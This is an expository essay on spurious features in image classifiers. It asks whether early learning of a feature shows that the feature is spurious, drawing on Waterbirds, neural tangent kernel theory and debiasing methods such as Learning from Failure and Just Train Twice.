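# Can the speed at which a network learns a feature show that the feature is spurious?

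## Spurious features and the argument from early learning

An image classifier assigns a picture one of a fixed set of labels. Most classifiers today are neural networks, which are functions with a great many adjustable numbers. Training changes those numbers in small steps until the outputs match the labels on a large set of examples. The designer supplies labeled examples but no rule for labeling pictures, and for most interesting tasks could not write one. The network can therefore learn a rule that fits the examples but is not what the designer wanted. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a network that recognizes cows on pasture but fails on a cow at the beach because it relied on grass as a cue for "cow".

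Researchers call a cue like the grass a spurious feature or a shortcut. The two terms are near-synonyms, as Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) note in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, though "shortcut" tends to suggest a feature that a model learns easily. A feature can be easy to learn without being unwanted, but several methods for repairing networks that rely on such cues treat early learning as a sign that a feature is unwanted.

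### Waterbirds

The usual test case is a dataset called Waterbirds. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built it by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. Seabirds and waterfowl (gulls, puffins, mallards) get the label "waterbird", and every other species gets "landbird". The backgrounds show either water, meaning ocean or lake, or land, meaning bamboo or broadleaf forest. In the training set 95% of the waterbirds appear on water and 95% of the landbirds on land. Of the 4,795 training images, only 56 show a waterbird on land. (The labels have a known flaw: according to *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025), three of the "waterbird" species are really landbirds.)

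A classifier that sorted the pictures only by background would get 95% of the training images right, but it would get every waterbird in a forest wrong. It would do no better than chance on Sagawa and colleagues' test set, where each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds.

Here the bird's shape and plumage are the core feature, which is the property of the input that the designer wants the model to use. The background is the spurious feature. It predicts the label in the training data, but the designer does not want the model to use it, since the link may fail elsewhere. *Learning from Failure* (Nam, Cha and colleagues, 2020) calls a training sample bias-aligned if the spurious feature predicts its label correctly and bias-conflicting if it does not. A gull over the ocean is bias-aligned, and a gull in a bamboo forest is bias-conflicting.

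Crossing the two kinds of bird with the two kinds of background gives four groups. A group label is an annotation that records a sample's value of the spurious feature in addition to its class, so that each image carries a pair such as (waterbird, land). Ordinary training makes no use of these pairs. It follows empirical risk minimization (ERM), which means choosing the parameters $\theta$ with the smallest average loss over the $n$ training samples:

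$$\hat{\theta}_{\text{ERM}} = \arg\min_{\theta} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; (x_i, y_i))$$

where $\ell$ measures how far the model's output for the image $x_i$ lies from the label $y_i$. An average can hide a disaster in a small group. Researchers therefore also report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever combination of class and spurious feature the model handles worst:

$$\min_{g} \Pr[f_\theta(x) = y \mid (x,y) \text{ in group } g]$$

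When Sagawa and colleagues trained a standard image network on Waterbirds with ERM, it classified every training image correctly, including all 56 images of waterbirds on land. On new images, its average accuracy was 97.3% and its worst-group accuracy was 60.0%. The two figures can differ this much because the average weights each group by its share of the training set. The network can misclassify two in five images from a group with about 1% of the weight while lowering the average by only half a percentage point.

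### Colored MNIST, CelebA and Dominoes

Three other datasets recur in this literature. Colored MNIST consists of handwritten digits tinted so that each digit nearly always appears in its own colour. The digit is the core feature and the colour is the spurious one. Nam and colleagues vary the share of training samples that are bias-aligned, meaning that the digit has its usual colour, from 95% to 99.5%.

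CelebA consists of photographs of celebrities' faces. The task is to tell blond hair from dark, and the spurious feature is gender. The correlation between the two was not added artificially. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show a blond man, and *Freeze then Train* (2022) reports that 94.3% of the blond faces are women.

A Dominoes image stacks two pictures like the halves of a domino, for instance a handwritten 0 or 1 above a photograph of a car or a truck. Murali, Puli and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Distribution Shift*, treat the top picture as spurious and the bottom one as core. In the training data, the two halves are perfectly correlated. To test which half a trained network uses, the researchers blank out the top and check whether the network stays accurate.

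### Spurious for what purpose?

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) used domino images, which stack a digit on top of a vehicle. It described the two halves only as simple and complex, and each half fully predicted the label. The vehicle becomes the "core" feature and the digit the "spurious" one only when someone decides that the task is to recognise vehicles, since nothing in the images themselves makes that distinction.

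The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) formally defines spurious correlations relative to the intended task. A task maps input features to a target, and some subset of those features is relevant to solving it as intended. A correlation between the target and any feature outside that subset is spurious. The definition takes the relevant subset as given and provides no way to compute it. The survey notes that in Waterbirds, its running example, the background would be core and the bird spurious if the designer wanted the decision to be based on habitat.

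Suppose an ecologist wants to sort photographs into wetland and forest, and uses the Waterbirds images as training data. The images are the same, and the new labels agree with the bird labels on 95% of them. But the background, which was spurious for the bird classifier, is now the correct feature, and a network that relied on the bird would be taking a shortcut.

Murali and colleagues call a feature spurious if it correlates with the label in the training data but not in the test data. This definition is precise and doesn't mention a purpose, but somebody has to choose the test data, and that choice depends on a purpose. Bell and Wang (2024) point out in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* that no correlation holds under every possible distribution of data, so requiring correlations to hold under all of them would make every correlation spurious. They add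 that researchers rarely specify which distributions they have in mind.

Statistics has an older definition, on which a correlation is spurious if it is not causal. This definition seems more promising because causation does not depend on anybody's intentions, but it does not settle whether a designer would object to a network using the correlation. In Bell and Wang's counterexample, the tidal range and the brightness of the night both depend on the phase of the moon, and neither affects the other. The correlation between them is spurious in the statistical sense, but it is stable, and someone forecasting tides could make good use of it.

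Machine learning researchers mostly do not use the causal definition. Bell and Wang coded 287 papers by the reason each gave for objecting to a correlation, allowing more than one reason per paper. Failure on new data was a reason in 126 papers, irrelevance to the task in 104, social or ethical harm in 80, and a difference from how humans do the task in 53. Twelve papers used a causal account. These counts describe how researchers write, so they are weaker evidence than the habitat example about what spuriousness is. They do show that researchers use the word for several different objections, and one objection can apply to a feature when another does not. For example, a texture cue that no human would use may still work well on new photographs.

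### The price of group labels

Good remedies exist if the designer can identify and annotate the spurious feature. One is group DRO (distributionally robust optimization), which replaces the average loss in ERM with the loss of the worst group. Sagawa and colleagues trained models with group DRO, stopping early to prevent memorization, and reached a worst-group accuracy of 86.0% on Waterbirds and 88.3% on CelebA, compared with 60.0% and 41.1% for fully trained ERM models.

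The remedy needs a group label on every training sample. Waterbirds has these labels because its creators chose the background for each bird, and CelebA comes with gender annotations. Most datasets have neither advantage. Nam and colleagues call collecting such labels laborious and expensive, because annotators must clearly understand the bias before they can mark it. Discovering the bias can take more work than marking it. Geirhos and colleagues describe a pneumonia detector that had learned to recognise hospitals, partly from a metal token visible in the X-ray. Annotators probably wouldn't have thought to label the token before the detector failed on scans from a new hospital.

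The labels don't have to be exact. In a further CelebA experiment, Sagawa and colleagues withheld the gender label and instead gave group DRO the attribute "wearing lipstick", along with four irrelevant ones such as eyeglasses. Worst-group accuracy was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% with the true label and 37.8% for ERM under the same heavy regularization, so the proxy recovered most of the benefit. But lipstick is a good proxy for gender, and somebody had to suspect gender, or something close to it, to include lipstick among the attributes.

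A substitute would therefore be valuable, ideally one that the experimenter can get from the training run itself, without annotating data or already suspecting a particular feature. Learning speed is the leading candidate. A learning-speed criterion is any rule that marks a feature, or the samples that the feature fits, as spurious because the network learns the feature early or easily. Nam and colleagues' debiasing method, Learning from Failure, uses such a rule, which they describe as a "cheaper, yet generic form of human knowledge".

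### The argument

Written out, the reasoning behind such a criterion goes like this:

1. Networks learn easier features first.
2. Harmful spurious features are easier to learn than core features.
3. So the feature that a network learns first is spurious.

Murali and colleagues give the closest published version of the argument, also with numbered premises. They hold that spurious features hurt generalization only when they are easier than the core features, that the early layers of a network tend to learn easy features, and that networks learn easy features much sooner than hard ones. Their conclusion is more careful than line 3. They conjecture that watching what the early layers learn at the start of training "can help identify the harmful spurious features".

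Premise 1 has decent support on the datasets above. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (Li, Gai and Zhang, 2026) reports that a network trained on a two-class version of Colored MNIST learned colour rapidly at the start, and that the digit became dominant only later. The Waterbirds results of Sagawa and colleagues also support the premise. After one pass through the training data, their ERM model had an average test accuracy of 93.8% but a worst-group accuracy of 6.7%. After 300 passes, worst-group accuracy was 60.0%. A network that learned the background first and the bird later would produce roughly this pattern, although the rarity of the worst group would also hold back its accuracy. Shah and colleagues found a more extreme effect, in which networks relied only on the simplest feature and ignored complex ones that predicted the label just as well.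 Their result concerns which features the network ends up using, which is related to the order of learning but is not the same thing.

Premise 2 needs the word "harmful" because some spurious features are so hard to learn that the network doesn't use them. Murali and colleagues imagine a task of telling even digits from odd, where a second number in the corner of each image is composite for even digits and prime for odd ones. Recognising the digit is easier than working out whether the second number is prime, so the network won't learn the spurious feature and it does no harm. Nam and colleagues call such a bias benign, and they call a bias malignant if it lowers accuracy on balanced data. The restricted premise is plausible, and Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) observe in *Complexity Matters* that existing research often assumes spurious features are easier to learn. There is a partial explanation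 for backgrounds. Hermann and colleagues showed that a network can rely more on whichever of two objects covers more pixels, even when that object predicts the label less well, and a background usually covers more pixels than a bird.

Even if both premises are true, line 3 does not follow. According to premise 2, harmful spurious features are easy, but the conclusion requires that easy features be spurious. The premises imply only that if the data contain a harmful spurious feature, the network will learn it before the core feature. When the data contain none, the network still learns something first, and that may be the feature the designer wanted. In the ecologist's habitat classifier, for example, the background is the core feature and the bird is spurious. The background is easy, so the network learns it first, consistent with premise 1. The bird is harder than the background, so it does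 no harm, consistent with premise 2. Yet line 3 wrongly implies that the background is spurious.

What would close the gap is a premise about core features:

- (2a) Every core feature is harder to learn than some feature that the designer does not want.

(1) and (2a) do imply that the first feature learned is not a core one, which makes premise 2 unnecessary. The argument then depends entirely on (2a), which is true of Waterbirds when the task is naming birds but false of the same pictures when the task is naming habitats.

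Li and colleagues characterize shortcuts as features that are "easy to learn yet ultimately misleading". This makes something like premise 2 true by definition, but it does not help the argument, because a fast learning curve is evidence that a feature is easy to learn, not that it is misleading.

A defender of the criterion might retreat to probabilities and say that early learning merely makes a feature more likely to be spurious. Write $E$ for "the network learns this feature early", and $S$ and $C$ for "it is spurious" and "it is core". Bayes' rule gives

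$$\frac{P(S \mid E)}{P(C \mid E)} = \frac{P(E \mid S)}{P(E \mid C)} \cdot \frac{P(S)}{P(C)}$$

Premise 2 bears mainly on $P(E \mid S)$, the chance that a spurious feature is learned early. Suppose that chance is 90%. If core features are also learned early 90% of the time, seeing a feature learned early is no evidence that it is spurious. If core features are learned early only 10% of the time, the same observation multiplies the odds that the feature is spurious by nine. So the probabilistic version of the argument, like the deductive one, needs a fact about core features. In this case, the designer needs to know how often the wanted feature is also easy to learn in tasks like the one at hand.

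## What "learned early" means and why some features come first

Premise 1 of the argument was that networks learn easier features first. If "easier" only means "learned sooner", the premise is true by definition. It predicts something only if researchers can measure how easy a feature is independently of when the network learns it. Researchers use several measures of ease. These tend to agree on average, but they measure different things, so a feature can be easy on one and hard on another.

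### Measuring ease and speed

The most literal measure of when a network learns an image is the training step after which its prediction for that image no longer changes, whether or not the prediction is correct. Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021) call this the iteration learned in *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*. They adapted it from Toneva and colleagues, who used the step after which the network always predicts the correct class.

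This measure applies to individual images rather than features. If a network correctly classifies a gull over the ocean after one pass through the data, it may have learned to recognize the gull or the ocean, and the timing doesn't show which. Only images on which the two features point to different labels can separate them. If the network calls a gull in a bamboo forest a landbird for fifty passes and a waterbird from then on, it probably learned the background first, although it may also have memorized that one picture. To draw a learning curve for the background, a researcher has to label test images by background and track how often the network's answers match those labels, which requires the kind of annotation that label-free methods are meant to avoid.

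Another approach is to look inside the network. Each layer turns an image into a list of numbers, its activations, and a researcher can train a simple classifier to predict a feature from them. If a linear classifier succeeds, the feature is linearly decodable at that layer. A researcher can measure decodability before training starts, while the network's weights are still random, as Hermann and Lampinen did in 2020. Hermann and colleagues report that when those networks were given pairs of image features that predicted the label equally well, they typically came to represent whichever feature had been more decodable at the start. This is non-circular evidence for premise 1. However, decodability doesn't show that the network uses a feature, because the activations may still contain information about the background when the network's final answer no longer depends on it.

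Prediction depth, which Baldock and colleagues introduced, measures how much of the network an image needs. The computation goes as follows:

1. Run the training images through the trained network and store their activations at a series of layers, including the raw input and the final output.
2. For the image in question, find the 30 training images with the most similar activations at each of these layers, and let them vote on the class.
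3. Find the earliest layer from which the vote matches the network's final answer and goes on matching it at every later layer. That layer is the prediction depth.

Suppose a network has six such layers, numbered 0 to 5, and its final answer for a picture is "waterbird". If the votes are land, water, land, water, water, water, the prediction depth is 3. The water vote at layer 1 doesn't count, because the vote at layer 2 is land again.

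In ResNet-18, a standard image network, Baldock and colleagues found that the answer was fixed at the input for clear, typical pictures, but only at the output for confusing or mislabeled ones. Average depth was lowest for a dataset of clothing, higher for house numbers, and highest for a dataset with a hundred kinds of object. Murali and colleagues extended the measure to networks in the middle of training. In a two-class task, they treat the depth as undefined if the vote comes within 0.1 of an even split at any of the last three layers. In a network trained to read chest X-rays, the images with shallow depths had already appeared after the first pass through the training data. Their number then stayed nearly constant, while images with undefined depth gradually accumulated in the late layers.

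Baldock and colleagues trained 250 networks on each of four datasets and found that, on average, predictions settled earlier in training for images with a smaller prediction depth. The two measures need not match for a single image, because iteration learned depends on the history of training, while prediction depth describes the network at one moment. For example, the answer for an image can flip late in training and still end up being determined by the first few layers.

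The meaning of a shallow depth is also open to dispute. Murali and colleagues treat a cluster of images at the first layers as suspicious, especially if the task is hard for people. Baldock and colleagues found that predictions on held-out images were more likely to be correct when their depth was smaller. Both can be right, because the held-out images came from the same source as the training images, so a shortcut still works on them. But on ordinary data a shallow depth mostly indicates a reliable prediction, and treating it as a warning requires some further reason.

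### Usable information

Murali and colleagues also use a measure from information theory. The usual quantity, the mutual information between image and label, is no good as a measure of ease. If somebody encrypted every image without losing any data, the mutual information would stay the same, though the task would become hopeless for a network. Usable information avoids this by asking how much a particular family of models can extract. For one image $x$ with label $y$ it is

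$$\text{PVI}(x \to y) = -\log_2 g[\varnothing](y) + \log_2 g'[x](y)$$

Here $g$ and $g'$ are two models from the family, $g$ trained to predict the label without the image and $g'$ trained with it. Each term uses the probability that the model assigns to the correct label. With two equally common classes, $g$ assigns 0.5, so the first term is 1. If $g'$ assigns 0.9, the image supplies about 0.85 bits. If $g'$ assigns only 0.1, the total is about −2.3 bits, which means the prediction is worse with the image than without it.

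Murali and colleagues compared this measure with prediction depth on X-rays for pneumothorax, a collapsed lung. Doctors treat the condition with a chest drain, which is visible in the image. In one version of the data every patient with the condition had a drain, and in the other none did, while the healthy patients were the same in both. In a 121-layer network, the mean prediction depth was 53 with the drains and 75 without them. The average log-probability of the correct label was −0.12 with the drains and −0.23 without them, so the drains made more information usable. On simpler images, ranking several datasets by the uncertainty of an ensemble of linear models gave the same order as ranking them by prediction depth.

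They also prove that if prediction depths in one dataset are sufficiently smaller than in another, the first dataset has more usable information. The proof assumes that more than half of the images in one dataset have small prediction depths, that the same share of images in the other have large ones, and that each layer adds a bounded amount of information. If the two sets of depths overlap heavily, the result doesn't establish which dataset has more usable information.

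### Predictivity and availability

The measures so far mix two properties that can make a network more likely to use a feature. One is how reliably the feature predicts the label, and the other is how easily the network can extract it. Hermann and colleagues call these predictivity and availability, and built artificial data in which they could set each separately.

Every input starts from two hidden numbers, one for the core feature and one for the shortcut. Each number is a noisy version of the label, which is either +1 or −1. A feature's predictivity is the probability that its number has the same sign as the label. The researchers multiply each number by a factor, place it along a random direction in a 100-dimensional space, and add the two resulting vectors. A larger factor makes a feature more available without changing its predictivity. They can also pass a feature through a random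 nonlinear network first, which makes it harder to recover.

When both features had a predictivity of 90%, networks relied more on the one with the larger factor. When a feature's factor was large enough, networks preferred it even though it predicted less well. Some reliance on a shortcut can be statistically optimal, so Hermann and colleagues counted only the reliance beyond an optimal classifier's. In one set of runs, the shortcut had a predictivity of 85% and a factor 64 times the core feature's, and this excess reliance grew as they added layers to the network.

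Availability in this sense concerns which features a trained network relies on, which is different from how quickly it learns them. A network could learn a feature quickly and still end up giving it little weight. The theory of very wide networks shows how that can happen, and it also gives the best explanation we have of premise 1.

### Why some patterns come first

Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, apply this theory to shortcuts. Let $f$ be the list of a network's outputs on all the training images, $Y$ the list of their labels and $\omega$ the network's parameters. Training by gradient descent in very small steps changes the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss $L$:

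$$\frac{d\omega}{dt} = -\eta\, \nabla_\omega L$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. The outputs depend on the parameters, so by the chain rule they change as

$$\frac{df}{dt} = -\eta\, K\, \nabla_f L, \qquad K_{ij} = \nabla_\omega f(x_i) \cdot \nabla_\omega f(x_j)$$

The matrix $K$ is the neural tangent kernel (NTK). Its entry $K_{ij}$ measures how far a training step on image $j$ moves the output for image $i$, and is large when the network treats the two images as similar.

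In an ordinary network $K$ changes as training goes on. As the network becomes infinitely wide, however, $K$ stays fixed at its initial value, and the equation becomes easy to solve. With squared loss, $\nabla_f L$ is simply $f - Y$. The error $Y - f$ then shrinks at a rate set by $K$, separately along each eigenvector $v_i$ of $K$ with eigenvalue $\lambda_i$. If the outputs start at zero,

$$\langle v_i,\, Y - f(t)\rangle = e^{-\eta \lambda_i t}\, \langle v_i,\, Y\rangle$$

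An eigenvector is a pattern of outputs over the training set. For example, it might be roughly +1 on every picture with water and −1 on every picture with land. The term $\langle v_i, Y\rangle$ measures how well the pattern matches the labels, which is close to what Hermann and colleagues mean by predictivity. The eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ sets how fast the network learns the pattern. It depends only on the images and the network's initial weights, so a researcher could in principle compute it before training and without labels. In this setting, premise 1 is a substantive theorem that the network learns patterns with larger eigenvalues first.

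Lim and colleagues use this to score a feature by how closely a labeling of the images by that feature lines up with the eigenvectors that have large eigenvalues. Like Hermann and colleagues, they call their measure availability, but theirs is about how fast a network learns the feature rather than the network's use of it.

### Frequency alone can produce the gap

Suppose 100 training images fall into two groups, of 95 and 5, and the network treats images within a group as identical ($K_{ij} = 1$) and images from different groups as unrelated ($K_{ij} = 0$). The kernel then has one block of ones for each group, and its nonzero eigenvalues are 95 and 5. Training on any one image improves the network's output on every image in its group, so the network learns the large group's pattern 19 times as fast as the small group's.

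Lim and colleagues prove a version of this in which images within a group vary. They take a linear network, for which the kernel is the inner product of two inputs, and data drawn from a mixture of Gaussian clusters. Cluster $k$ has a share $\pi_k$ of the data, a mean $\mu_k$ and a variance $\sigma_k^2$ in every direction. The patterns that the network learns independently are then projections of the input onto certain directions $v$, with eigenvalues

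$$\lambda = \sum_k \pi_k \sigma_k^2 + a, \qquad \text{where} \quad \Big(\sum_k \pi_k \mu_k \mu_k^\top\Big) v = a\,v$$

Suppose two clusters have means of length 1 at right angles to each other, shares of 0.95 and 0.05, and a variance of 0.1. Each cluster's mean is then one of the directions $v$, and $a$ is the cluster's share. The eigenvalues are $0.1 + 0.95 = 1.05$ and $0.1 + 0.05 = 0.15$, so the network learns the frequent cluster's direction seven times as fast as the rare cluster's. When the error along the frequent cluster's direction has fallen to 5% of its starting value, the error along the rare cluster's direction is still at 65% of its starting value.

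Neither cluster in this example is simpler than the other, so the whole gap comes from frequency. But a strong enough signal can make up for low frequency. If the rare cluster's mean had length 5 instead of 1, its eigenvalue would be $0.1 + 0.05 \times 25 = 1.35$, and the network would learn its direction first.

The same setting also shows how speed and final reliance can come apart. Suppose that the two clusters have opposite labels. For means at right angles, Lim and colleagues derive the weight that each direction has in the trained network:

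$$|w_k| = \frac{\pi_k \lVert\mu_k\rVert}{\sum_i \pi_i \sigma_i^2 + \pi_k \lVert\mu_k\rVert^2}$$

With means of length 1, this gives 0.90 for the frequent cluster and 0.33 for the rare one. The network would correctly classify about 99.9% of new samples from the frequent cluster and about 86% from the rare one. If the clusters were equally common, it would get nearly 99% right in both. So in this case the feature learned first also has more influence at the end. But when the variance is zero, the two weights are equal and the network relies on both directions to the same degree, even though the gap in learning speed has grown to a factor of 19.

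This helps reconcile Lim and colleagues' findings with a theorem of Hermann and colleagues that linear networks have no bias toward more available features. Hermann and colleagues varied the strength of features, not their frequency, and assumed that the variance was very small. Lim and colleagues point out that frequency has no effect on the final weights in that limit. Hermann and colleagues do derive a bias for networks with the common ReLU nonlinearity, which replaces negative values with zero. If two features predict the label equally well, such a network is more sensitive to the one with the larger amplification factor. Their proof uses an approximation to the kernel and covers only networks with a single hidden layer.

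Real networks are neither linear nor infinitely wide, so Lim and colleagues also measured the kernel in networks during training. After 1,000 training steps on Colored MNIST with a small ReLU network, the availability score was 0.098 higher for labels based on colour than for the true labels, with a spread of 0.013 across five runs. In a similar dataset where a white patch indicated the label, the score rose as the patch grew from one pixel to seven by seven.

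Their evidence from photographs is weaker. On Waterbirds they scored a "shortcut label" instead of the background itself. They built this label from the trained network's majority answer for each of the four groups in the test set, and it was "waterbird" only for waterbirds on water. It scored higher than the true label, but the researchers had chosen it to match what the network ended up doing. The average difference with the usual loss function was only 0.015, and the reported spread was 0.045. In another Waterbirds experiment, they did not detect a shortcut that the network learned late when they used the score.

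### A simple feature against a complex one

The kernel calculation treats the network's measure of similarity between inputs as fixed, but real networks change it as they learn. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) analyses a case without that restriction, in which the two features differ in complexity.

Each input is a list of $d$ numbers, all +1 or −1. The label is +1 if the first two numbers differ and −1 if they are the same, a rule known as exclusive or (XOR). Neither number alone carries information about the label, and no weighted sum of the two does better than chance, so a network has to learn how they interact. The third number is the spurious feature. It equals the label in the majority group and has the opposite sign in the minority group, which makes up a fraction $q$ of the samples. The remaining numbers are noise.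 The network has one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, and training uses a fresh batch of samples at every step.

LaBonte and Muthukumar divide training into phases:

- **Phase Ia.** Each neuron has a weight on the third number and an output weight, and both start with random signs. A neuron helps to predict the label from the third number only if the signs match. Training makes them match almost at once, after about $\sqrt{\log d / d}\,/\eta$ steps.
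- **Phase Ib.** The weights on the third number grow by a roughly constant factor per step. The weights that detect XOR can grow in the same way, but the increments that get them started are smaller by a factor of about $\sqrt{d}$. The reason is that XOR affects a neuron's early training only through inputs that leave the neuron close to the bend in its ReLU, and few inputs do. After about $\log\log d\,/\eta$ steps, the network's answer is simply the third number on nearly every input.
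- **Phase II.** This phase takes up most of the training. The network already classifies the majority samples correctly and with growing confidence, so they contribute less and less to further learning. The minority samples are all wrong, but there are too few of them to change much. The growth of the XOR weights falls off exponentially as the network's confidence on the majority rises.

The main theorem describes the state after about $\log d\,/\eta$ steps, roughly the time the network would need to learn XOR if the third number were uninformative. With probability at least $1 - d^{-C}$ for a large constant $C$,

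$$\text{accuracy on the majority} \ge 1 - d^{-C}, \qquad \text{accuracy on the minority} \le d^{-C}$$

As the dimension grows, minority accuracy goes to zero, which is far worse than guessing. This happens even though XOR, unlike the third number, would classify every sample correctly.

The theorem holds only if $q$ is much smaller than $1/\log d$, so the minority has to shrink as the dimension grows. A dataset with a fixed minority of 5%, like Waterbirds, would violate this condition once $d$ is large enough. But LaBonte and Muthukumar need the condition only for Phase II. Their analysis of the first two phases also covers a fixed minority, so their result that the network learns the simple feature first is more general than their result that this feature stays dominant.

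With a fixed minority, later training can go differently. In simulations with $d = 100$ and a large enough $q$, the weights on the third number grew, overshot and shrank again. Around step 500 several neurons learned XOR, and the network went on to classify both groups correctly. Other neurons continued to track the third number, the spurious feature.

LaBonte and Muthukumar have no full proof for this case, but they solve a simplified model of a single neuron. In that model XOR always catches up, after a time (in steps multiplied by the learning rate) of

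$$\tau^* = \frac{\log(\sqrt{\gamma}/s)}{2q(1-q)\gamma}, \qquad \gamma = \log\frac{1-q}{q}$$

where $s$ is the neuron's initial weight on XOR. With $s = 0.01$, the time is about 18 for a minority of 5% and about 59 for a minority of 1%. A researcher who stopped training at 30 would find that XOR had won in one dataset and not in the other, although the two features are the same in both.

### The same feature in a different network

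How fast a feature is learned also depends on the network. Murali and colleagues describe a task of classifying digits as even or odd, where even digits have a white patch in the bottom left corner and odd digits have one in the bottom right. A plain fully connected network learns to use the patch and fails when the patch moves. Deep Sets, an architecture that cuts the image into pieces and combines them without regard to position, cannot distinguish a left patch from a right one, so it never learns the shortcut. Baldock and colleagues see a milder effect of architecture. The prediction depths of individual images correlate more strongly between two convolutional networks than between a convolutional network and a fully connected one.

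The same architecture can learn features in a different order if it starts from different weights. Lim and colleagues trained ResNet-18 to tell cats from dogs on photographs in which 95% of the cats were dark and 95% of the dogs were light. Starting from random weights, the network had a higher availability score for the shortcut label, which was based largely on colour, and came to depend on it. They then repeated the experiment, using the same photographs and labels, with a network already trained to classify ImageNet, a large collection of photographs that includes many cats and dogs. This time the true label had the higher score throughout training, and the network relied more on the animal. A rule that marks the easier feature as spurious would therefore have marked colour in the first run but the animal in the second.

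Premise 1 is therefore well supported if "easier" means easier for a given network, with given starting weights, on a given set of images. How easy a feature is to learn depends on some mix of how often it occurs, how strong its signal is, how complex a rule it takes to extract it, and how well it suits the network. None of these depends on what the designer wants. In the kernel theory this holds exactly, because the eigenvalues are computed from the images and the initial weights, without the labels. The bird classifier and the ecologist's habitat classifier use the same photographs. If both start from the same weights, the pattern "water or land in the background" has the same eigenvalue in both, and the error along it shrinks at the same rate whether the background is the shortcut or the target.

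## How debiasing methods use what is learned first

How fast a network learns a feature gives no information about what the designer wants, but the training labels give some. Debiasing methods combine the two by treating the training samples that a network still gets wrong early on as probably bias-conflicting. A list of these samples can replace the missing group labels, and another round of training can give the listed samples more weight.

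This works best while the network has learned the spurious feature but not yet the core one. The methods differ mostly in how they prolong that state or detect it before it ends.

### Amplifying the first feature

Nam and colleagues built Learning from Failure on a difference between two loss curves. When they trained a network to read the digits in Colored MNIST, the loss on bias-aligned samples soon fell to almost zero. The loss on bias-conflicting samples rose at first, and fell only once the aligned samples were nearly fitted. (With colour as the target and the digit as the bias, the two curves nearly coincided.)

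The method trains two networks at the same time. The biased network, $f_B$, should learn only the spurious feature. The debiased network, $f_D$, trains on the same samples but with large weights on those where $f_B$ has a high loss.

Ordinary training would not keep $f_B$ biased for long. The usual loss is cross-entropy (CE), which is $-\log p$ when the network assigns probability $p$ to the correct label. A sample that the network already classifies well contributes little to further learning, so the conflicting samples gradually take over. Nam and colleagues therefore train $f_B$ with generalized cross-entropy (GCE):

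$$\text{GCE} = \frac{1-p^q}{q}, \qquad \nabla_\theta\, \text{GCE} = p^q\, \nabla_\theta\, \text{CE}$$

As $q$ approaches 0, this becomes ordinary cross-entropy. Nam and colleagues set $q$ to 0.7.

Suppose $f_B$ has begun to rely on colour and gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 for an aligned sample and 0.01 for a conflicting one. Under cross-entropy, each sample pushes up the network's score for the correct label with a strength of $1-p$, which is 0.1 for the aligned sample and 0.99 for the conflicting one. Multiplying these by $p^q$, which is 0.93 for the aligned sample and 0.04 for the conflicting one, gives 0.093 and 0.039. The aligned sample now has more than twice the effect of the conflicting one, up from about a tenth, so training keeps reinforcing whatever $f_B$ learned first.

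Zhang and Sabuncu introduced this loss in 2018 to stop networks from fitting mislabeled samples. A mislabeled picture also has a low $p$, and the formula does not distinguish it from a correctly labeled picture with an unusual background. On a dataset with many wrong labels, the training of $f_D$ would concentrate on the mislabeled pictures.

The weight of a sample in the training of $f_D$ is

$$W = \frac{\text{CE}_B}{\text{CE}_B + \text{CE}_D}$$

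where $\text{CE}_B$ and $\text{CE}_D$ are the cross-entropy losses of the two networks on that sample. Take one digit in its usual colour and one in an unusual colour, early in training. Suppose $f_D$ assigns the correct label a probability of 0.5 for both, a loss of 0.69. The biased network relies on colour, so it assigns 0.99 to the correct label of the aligned sample (a loss of 0.01) and 0.01 to that of the conflicting sample (a loss of 4.61). The weights are

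$$W_{\text{aligned}} = \frac{0.01}{0.01+0.69} \approx 0.014, \qquad W_{\text{conflicting}} = \frac{4.61}{4.61+0.69} \approx 0.87$$

The conflicting sample gets about 61 times the weight of the aligned one. If 0.5% of the training samples are conflicting and every sample behaves like one of these two, the conflicting samples carry 23% of the total weight.

With that share of aligned samples, Learning from Failure raised accuracy on Colored MNIST from 35.34% to 63.39%, measured on test images in which digit and colour were uncorrelated. Group DRO, which used the colour labels, reached 59.67%. On CelebA hair colour, Learning from Failure raised accuracy averaged over the four groups from 70.25% to 84.24%, close to group DRO's 85.43%.

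In a further experiment, the method's whole gain over ERM depended on the amplification. With 99% aligned samples, ERM reached 50.34% on Colored MNIST and the full method reached 74.01%. When Nam and colleagues trained $f_B$ with ordinary cross-entropy instead, the method reached only 49.90%. A network trained with cross-entropy also partly learns the digit and gets about half of the conflicting samples right, so its losses don't separate aligned from conflicting samples well enough.

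### Stopping early and collecting mistakes

A simpler way to keep a network from learning the core feature is to stop training it. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, proposed the following procedure:

1. Train a network with ERM for $T$ passes through the training data.
2. Collect every training sample that it misclassifies. This is the error set.
3. Make a new training set that contains each sample in the error set $\lambda$ times and every other sample once.
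4. Train a new network on this set with ERM.

The method takes an ordinary labeled dataset, and learning speed affects it only through $T$. On CelebA, Liu and colleagues used $T = 1$ and $\lambda = 50$. On Waterbirds, which is much smaller, they used $T = 60$ and $\lambda = 100$, with a low learning rate and heavy regularization, so "early" can mean quite different amounts of training. They chose these values for their worst-group accuracy on validation images with group labels.

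Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 86.7%, compared with 72.6% for ERM, 78.0% for Learning from Failure and 91.4% for group DRO. On CelebA it was 81.1%, compared with 47.2% for ERM, 77.2% for Learning from Failure and 88.9% for group DRO.

Liu and colleagues then used the group labels to check what the error set contained. It included 87.5% of the waterbirds on land, the worst group, or about 49 of the 56 images. These made up only 19.1% of the error set, so the set must have held roughly 257 images. Most of the others were not bias-conflicting. Waterbirds on water are about 22% of the training data, but they appeared in the error set at 2.4 times that rate, making up about 53% of it.

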